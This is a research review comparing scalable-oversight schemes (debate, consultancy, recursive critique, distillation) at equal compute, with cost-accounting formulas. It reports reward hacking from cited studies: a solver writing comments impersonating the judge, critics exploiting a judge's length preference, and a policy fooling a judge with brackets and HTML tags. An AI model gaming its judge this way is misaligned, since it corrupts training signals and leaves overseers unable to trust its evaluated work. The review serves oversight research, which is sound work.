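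Judging with one critique still clearly beat judging the answer alone, by 5.7 points even with the larger judge and simpler prompt. In that setup the critic and the judge are the same model, so the arm with a critique calls the model twice and the arm without one calls it once. A vote over a few independent checks would be the natural equal-compute baseline, but the experiment doesn't include one.

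### Equal advice from two experts

Jiang and colleagues provide a closer match on the experts' side. In their double consultancy, two experts wrote five turns of argument each without seeing the other's work, and the judge read both. In their debates, the experts also had five turns each but could respond to one another. The average accuracies over six combinations of judge and dataset for each of two pairs of experts were:

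- judge alone: 19.6%
- debate: 49.2%
- double consultancy: 57.0%
- disagreement resolution, in which the experts look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds: 62.1%

In eight of the twelve cases, having the experts write separately (double consultancy) beat having them argue against each other for the same number of turns (debate). Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive protocols generally outperform double consultancy, but their figures support this only for disagreement resolution.

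Debate appears to add almost 30 points over the judge alone, but the whole gain could come from narrowing the choice to two answers. On every question, one of the two experts was right, so picking one of their answers at random would score 50%. A fair baseline would show the judge both answers without any arguments.

Disagreement resolution has a similar problem. The experts agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases. Jiang and colleagues report how often the judge accepted the agreed answer only for GPT-4o-mini, which did so at least 99.5% of the time. The protocol's accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from the experts, and Jiang and colleagues say it assumes the experts are broadly honest.

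### Matching the time of human judges

For human judges, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, come closest to an equal-effort comparison. They asked 32 people to answer exam questions, compare pairs of answers, and then compare pairs of those critiques. A critique of critiques depends on two answers and two critiques, so with the final judgment it takes about five people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote over five independent answers. With 64 questions per exam, the accuracies were:

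| Exam | One answer | Vote over five answers | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| Average | 64.3% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

On average, the critiques score 16 points higher than a single answer but only 4.5 points higher than the vote, so about 70% of the gain could come from the extra work. The remaining lead appears in all five exams, but it is about as large as the margin of error if the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5. The effort estimate doesn't seem to put the vote at a disadvantage. On the mathematics exam, five answers took 73 minutes and the full chain of critiques took 74. On the Chinese exam, five answers took 89 minutes and the chain took 74.

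In an oversight scheme, AI models would write the earlier answers and critiques, so the human judge would spend time only on the last step. That step took about as long as answering a question from scratch, or less. If the models' work were as good as the participants', the gain at equal judge time would be the full 16 points, whereas the experiment supports a small gain at equal total effort.

Wen and colleagues also tried this with AI-written critiques. On hard mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% working alone for about 23 minutes per question, and 70.3% in about 21 minutes per question when they read two levels of output from Qwen2.5-72B. The model's own critiques were right 61.7% of the time, so people could have gotten most of the improvement by trusting the model.

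*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured what people believed before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise after assigned consultancy, which is expected because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

This design doesn't match time, because participants made the earlier judgment before reading anything about the subject. The debates were up to 600 words long, and a neutral article of that length might have helped as much or more. Choosing between the two statements at random would also have scored 50%, so the final accuracy is less impressive than the gain suggests.

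Models in the same study responded less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Larger panels of model judges brought no significant improvement. But those panels also read the debates, so their results don't show how well the same number of judges could have done without debate.

### A metric that rewards truth-telling

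Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for oversight in the first place. They propose the agent score difference, which compares the reward an expert would get for arguing for the truth with the reward it would get for arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the expert has argued for it. p_F is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the evaluator runs the protocol again with the expert arguing for that answer. If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29.

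OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes both experts completely and log 1 − log 1 = 0. The metric also doesn't depend on how often current models are truthful, so evaluators don't have to choose between assigned and open consultancy. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 90% of arguments for the right side and 60% of those for the wrong side. Treating those rates as probabilities gives a score of 0.41, whether the consultant picks the right side half the time or 84% of the time.

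In an experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 grade-school maths questions, with stronger models as experts. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values, so scores run from −2 to 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 1.23 for a single one-sided argument. Consultancy, where the judge could ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. They suggest that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

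Evaluations that use this metric still need to match compute. For a judge alone, the squared-error version reduces to 4p − 2, where p is the average probability assigned to the true answer, so anything that makes the lone judge more accurate also raises the score. The scores correspond to a p of about 0.81 for the judge alone and 0.85 for simultaneous debate, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 questions.

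The lone judge also had very little compute. The prompt limited its reply to the letter of its answer, so it had to solve each maths problem without writing any steps, whereas in a debate it could read the experts' reasoning. A few hundred tokens of its own reasoning might have closed the gap. The agent score difference is a better measure of what an oversight scheme achieves, but a fair comparison still has to show how that difference changes with the compute budget.

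### Buying trust with the judge's own compute

A defender of debate can object that accuracy per token is the wrong measure. An oversight scheme should give a reason to trust an answer, and the strong model's compute can't provide this by itself because the strong model is what needs checking. Human time also costs far more than tokens. If ten thousand expert tokens save a person an hour or expose one serious deception, the scheme may be worth using even if a simpler one gets more answers right on a benchmark. On this view, the right comparison holds the judge's effort equal and lets the experts use as much compute as they need.

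However, a judge that is itself a model can also use more compute, and its verdicts may be at least as trustworthy as those it reaches with a debate. When it checks an answer alone, the answer is the only text it reads that could have been written to persuade it. If it performed as well this way as with a debate, a cautious developer should prefer to leave out the debate, which adds text from models the developer doesn't trust. Such text can exploit the judge's biases. In the training experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), critics without a word limit learned to win by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

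Which side is right depends on why the judge makes mistakes. Voting over more checks helps only where the judge is usually right, whereas a critic might correct a consistent error by pointing to a specific test that the solution fails. The results from Elasky and colleagues partly support this, since most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. But they also show that changing the prompt raised the 35B judge's score by more than 8 points, so its score when judging alone was well below what it could achieve.

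None of these experiments gave a judge working alone the debate's full compute budget. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used a single answer from the lone judge, and Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a larger model but didn't give the original one more samples. Wen and colleagues matched human effort rather than model compute. It is still unknown whether a model judge given the same total compute as a debate would do as well as one that reads the debate.

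Elasky and colleagues' code release includes the stored outputs of their experiments, so testing this on their programming problems would require only new calls to the judge. By the token counts in the cost example, a full debate is equivalent to about 24 checks per problem, or some 23,000 calls for 976 problems. One critique is equivalent to five or six checks per problem. With the simpler prompt, a vote over those five or six checks would have to raise the 35B judge's macro-F1 from 74.6 to 84.7 to match the critique.

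## How to count training cost

Most of the schemes so far used models without further training, so counting the tokens used to answer questions covered nearly all of their compute. That count leaves out the training compute when researchers train the debaters, the critic or the model that writes subquestions. It leaves out the most after distillation, because the finished model answers in one call and the count excludes the many calls used to produce its training data.

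*AgentArk* (2026), for example, distilled multi-agent debate into a single model, which needs one generation per question. Two of its methods took about six and eight hours to train an 8-billion-parameter student on one H100 GPU. Those hours don't include the debates that produced the training data. All the distillation methods share that extra compute, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them, but it does affect comparisons with a model that needed no distillation.

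### What a training run costs

In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) generates complete attempts called rollouts. A judge or a program scores them, and an update changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a policy with N active parameters and a judge with M, the costs are roughly:

| Operation | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
| Generate a rollout | 2N |
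| Score it with a frozen reference copy of the policy, if the method uses one | 2N |
| Update the weights | 6N |
| Read or write text as the judge | 2M |

Generation takes the same compute per token as answering a user. An update takes three times as much because it runs the tokens forward through the model (2N) and then backward (about 4N) to work out how to change each weight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a total of 10N per rollout token, or 8N without a reference copy. Some implementations run the policy over each rollout once more before the update, which raises the 10N to 12N.

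These totals assume that the policy trains on every token it generates. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation took 89% of the compute and updates took 11%, but the formula without a reference copy would give 25% and 75%. The method discarded every group of rollouts with identical rewards, because such a group doesn't show which attempts were better. By the 2N and 6N rules, the run processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token it trained on, so an estimate based only on the training tokens would have missed most of the compute.

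Judge calls are also easy to leave out. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) excludes them from its training costs, along with validation and dataset construction, although the run made more judge calls than rollouts. Some responses needed two calls, and the system repeated failed calls.

A full account also includes several costs that don't depend on the length of the training run:

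- **Building the dataset.** If a model needs R attempts to produce one correct example, all R count. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds this sampling to the cost of training.
- **Failed runs and tuning.** A scheme that works only after ten trial runs cost eleven runs to develop, although someone who copies the final settings pays for one.
- **Human labels.** Evaluators should record these in hours or money. Elasky and colleagues add that people usually label outputs offline, which delays training and means that the labels increasingly describe an older version of the model.
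- **Hardware overhead.** FLOP estimates usually ignore communication between chips and the memory for training. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the compared methods share these costs, but a scheme that trains two models doesn't share them equally with a baseline that trains one.

The most visible stage of training can be the cheapest. *ML-Agent* (2025) puts the cost of training an agent for machine-learning engineering at $322.81. Collecting example runs from GPT-4o-mini cost $214.47, training on them cost $79.20, and reinforcement learning cost $29.14.

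### When distillation pays for itself

A system with a one-time cost C and a cost c per query costs C + qc after q queries. Suppose a distilled model has costs C₁ and c₁, and the scheme it replaces has costs C₀ and c₀. Their totals are equal when

C₁ + qc₁ = C₀ + qc₀,

so the distilled model pays for itself after

q* = (C₁ − C₀)/(c₀ − c₁)

queries. If it isn't cheaper per query, it never recovers a higher one-time cost. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula with C₀ = 0 and the price of a teacher's demonstrations as C₁.

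The following example uses invented round numbers. A debate takes 9,000 tokens per question and a single call takes 1,000. At 2N per token, that is 18,000N and 2,000N, so distilling the debate into a single call saves 16,000N per query. The one-time costs are:

1. Debates on 100,000 training questions cost 1.8 billion N.
2. One pass of training on the questions and final answers, at 1,000 tokens each and 6N per token, costs 0.6 billion N.
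3. Four discarded training runs of the same size cost 2.4 billion N.

The total is 4.8 billion N, and the distilled model saves that much compute after 300,000 queries. Leaving out the discarded runs would halve the number of queries to 150,000. If the debates had already taken place to answer customers' questions, their compute wouldn't count and the number would be 187,500.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly found that distillation was more efficient than ordinary supervised training only if the teacher model already existed or had other uses, and only below a compute threshold that depended on the student's size.

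Recovering the cost of a debate doesn't make the distilled model better value than the original model without a debate. Both use 2,000N per query, so the distilled model has to justify its training cost with higher accuracy. An equal-compute baseline would spread the training cost over the expected number of queries, Q, and give the original model

1 + C₁/(Qc₁)

samples per query. In the example, that is 9 samples if the system will answer 300,000 queries, 1.8 if it will answer 3 million, and 1.08 if it will answer 30 million. At high volumes the fair baseline is almost a single call, which favours trained schemes.

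To show that debate produced better training data than simple sampling, an evaluator also needs a student trained on majority votes. Voting over nine samples for each of the same 100,000 questions would also take 1.8 billion N of compute.

### Decomposition with a separate learning bill

*MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports one-time and per-task costs separately. The system learns to split up tasks by collecting reusable procedures from successful attempts and storing them in an external memory. The model's weights don't change, but the learning still uses tens of millions of tokens. Wang and colleagues tested the system on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld).

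Their figures make it possible to calculate when the learning pays for itself against ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting without a learned memory:

| Setting | Learning tokens | Tokens per task, ReAct / MetaDecomp | Score, ReAct / MetaDecomp | Tasks to recover the learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 23.0 million | 57,220 / 53,800 | 69.4 / 86.3 | 6,700 |
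| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 20.3 million | 49,400 / 42,600 | 79.6 / 94.5 | 3,000 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B | 65.9 million | 140,580 / 94,900 | 48.3 / 57.1 | 1,400 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 37.1 million | 149,820 / 103,300 | 56.5 / 69.5 | 800 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 35.4 million | 89,670 / 74,300 | 73.6 / 82.1 | 2,300 |

The test sets have 134 and 211 tasks, each run three times, so in every setting the evaluation was too short for MetaDecomp to save as many tokens as it used in learning. But MetaDecomp also scored higher, and a buyer may care more about tokens per solved task. In the first row, ReAct used about 82,500 tokens per success and MetaDecomp about 62,300. With that difference, the savings match the tokens used in learning after about 1,100 solved tasks.

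MetaDecomp had a higher success rate on ALFWorld than MPO, which supplies a plan at the start, but it used more tokens per task, so token savings there would never offset the compute used for learning. MetaDecomp also starts from MPO's plans in the main experiments, and its learning compute doesn't include the earlier training of MPO's planner. It doesn't depend heavily on those plans, since it scored 85.1% on ALFWorld with the 4B model when retrained without them in a single run.

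A break-even figure holds only if future tasks resemble the ones the system learned from. Wang and colleagues tried the ALFWorld memory on 480 tasks from eight other benchmarks, and it raised success only from 57.9% to 58.5%. It helped where the stored procedures covered most of a task, but lowered success by about 3 points where they covered only part of it.

The answer also depends on which one-time uses of compute an evaluator includes. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that saves enough tokens to offset its setup after about 28 queries. This figure covers only the 39,840 tokens needed to test each new model on 48 sample questions, and leaves out the system's own training. In *AIM* (2026), a trained component controls how the agents in a debate interact. Its setup includes using 137 million tokens to collect data for questions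 about videos. The system saves 51,129 tokens per query, so offsetting that takes about 2,686 queries.

### Google DeepMind's debate-training study

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of debate as a training method, in which one policy learned to act as both solver and critic. This is the study in which critics without a word limit exploited the judge's preference for long answers. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks were competition-style maths problems. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy was slightly less accurate than the judge before training but soon overtook it.

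The solver writes a solution, the critic attacks it, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes accept the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The single-player baseline has the same eight votes but no critic. In a third arm, a program compares the solver's answer with a reference answer, which gives a rough upper limit. These were the peak accuracies on held-out problems:

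| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 0.726 |
| Judge, with a critic | 0.747 |
| Reference answers | 0.773 |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with verified rewards. The baseline's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is known as reward hacking. The solver learned to write comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

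The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the difference in what happened after the peak. Kenton and colleagues give debate a 99.87% probability of having the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They pooled four debate runs and three baseline runs, and had one run with verified rewards. Choosing the best checkpoint may also favour debate slightly, because a long plateau offers more chances for a lucky high score than a short peak.

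Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the study that the developers keep only the solver's first answer at deployment. If both methods' answers are equally long, the methods then use the same compute per query, and all of debate's extra compute is used in training.

They describe that extra cost in three parts. Debate takes more training steps to reach its peak, partly because they cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and only half of each batch trains the solver. The two roles share weights, so training one may interfere with the other, but separate weights would double the memory. Debate also makes the software more complex and the training harder.

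### What the study held equal

Kenton and colleagues plot the methods against training steps, but they take peak accuracy from each run's best step, which came later for debate. The methods used the same number of judge votes per rollout. The paper expresses progress as a percentage of training and gives no totals for rollouts, tokens or FLOPs, so outsiders can't calculate the compute ratio.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose every solution and critique takes 4,000 tokens including hidden reasoning, and the judge has a quarter of the policy's parameters and processes 2,000 tokens per vote. In the study's debates, each batch trains either role on several alternative responses. If there are eight, the cost per trained response is:

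| Cost | Baseline | Debate, training the solver | Debate, training the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 8,000N | 8,000N | 1,000N (shared by eight critiques) |
| Critique | – | 8,000N | 8,000N |
| Eight judge votes | 8,000N | 8,000N | 8,000N |
| Update | 24,000N | 24,000N | 24,000N |
| Total | 40,000N | 48,000N | 41,000N |

When both methods train on the same number of responses per step, debate uses about 11% more compute per step. But half of its responses train the critic, so it uses 2.2 times as much compute for each solution it trains on. If the lower learning rate also meant four times as many steps, debate would use almost 4.5 times as much compute to reach its peak.

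Equal numbers of votes don't imply equal judging effort either. In the baseline, the judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial, so the judge did less work while the solver was learning to mislead it.

### Whether more compute could rescue the baseline

More steps of the same training would not have helped the baseline, because its accuracy was already falling. A system can avoid such a loss at answering time by leaving part of its budget unused. Doing the same in training requires knowing when to stop, and the judge's scores can't be used to decide that because they keep rising while accuracy falls.

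A small set of verified answers could reveal a drop in accuracy. If accuracy is near 73% and two checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 300 problems are enough for a five-point drop to exceed the 95% margin of error. With maths problems, the developers can reuse the reference answers for every checkpoint. On open-ended tasks, people would have to assess each checkpoint's new outputs, so every check would add human work. Early stopping would prevent the decline but would still leave the baseline at 0.726.

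The developers could instead spend more on the judge. More votes would not correct its consistent mistakes, and adding different judges may not either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that doubts shared by a panel of judges still pass into the trained model.

Longer reasoning by the judge looks more promising. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, the baseline exploited it faster. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a trend in the same direction among judges from one model family. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal by the solver brought the debate's accuracy almost up to that of a debate with the normal judge and no rebuttal. So some of debate's benefit might also come from the judge working harder. A baseline could test this by making the judge solve each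 problem from scratch, with as much compute as the critic used.

On maths problems, training can also leave out the judge and reward agreement among the policy's own samples, which turns the majority vote into a training method. *Blind Spots Travel* reports that this worked as well as training with an answer key and didn't pass on the judge's errors. This method would be a demanding baseline for debate on the DeepMind problems, though it can't replace a judge for essays or research plans.

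Some remedies for judge exploitation need little extra compute. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy fooled a small judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge could see the true answer. With a penalty on large gradients during training, a weaker judge gave the same result as a stronger one without the penalty. More training data may also help, because the DeepMind baseline exploited its judge faster when trained on only a fifth of the problems.

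Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation to defeat any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless training includes something to prevent it. They also tried two other single-player designs, which both did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared pairs of solutions, and the solver exploited it faster even with the total number of judgments held equal. In preliminary tests, debate with an untrained critic was no better than the baseline, which suggests that the extra model calls alone don't explain the gain. They cite contrasting evidence from Gould and colleagues (2026), who simulated training by choosing the best of several samples and found that a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

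Judge hacking was also a problem in debate, where the solver's accuracy collapsed when the critic had no word limit. The experiments that led to the word limit count toward debate's development compute, just as tuning a penalty would count toward the baseline's.

### The concurrent study by Wells and colleagues

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems against a weaker judge, with a single-player baseline and a run on verified rewards. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. Both studies are evidence that a solver can improve during debate training, but their results conflict on whether debate protects the judge.

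Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to task difficulty. The policy in Wells and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems, which came from the MATH dataset. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the study limited the policy's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, which left room for improvement.

That limit reduces the compute used per rollout, but it also rules out a comparison with the simplest alternative to training, which is to let the original model think for longer. If 2,000 more thinking tokens per query restored most of the lost accuracy, compute per query would rise by 4,000N, and the break-even formula would give the number of queries beyond which debate training would use less compute overall. The DeepMind policy had no such limit and still started below 67%, so its gains are harder to match just by allowing more reasoning.
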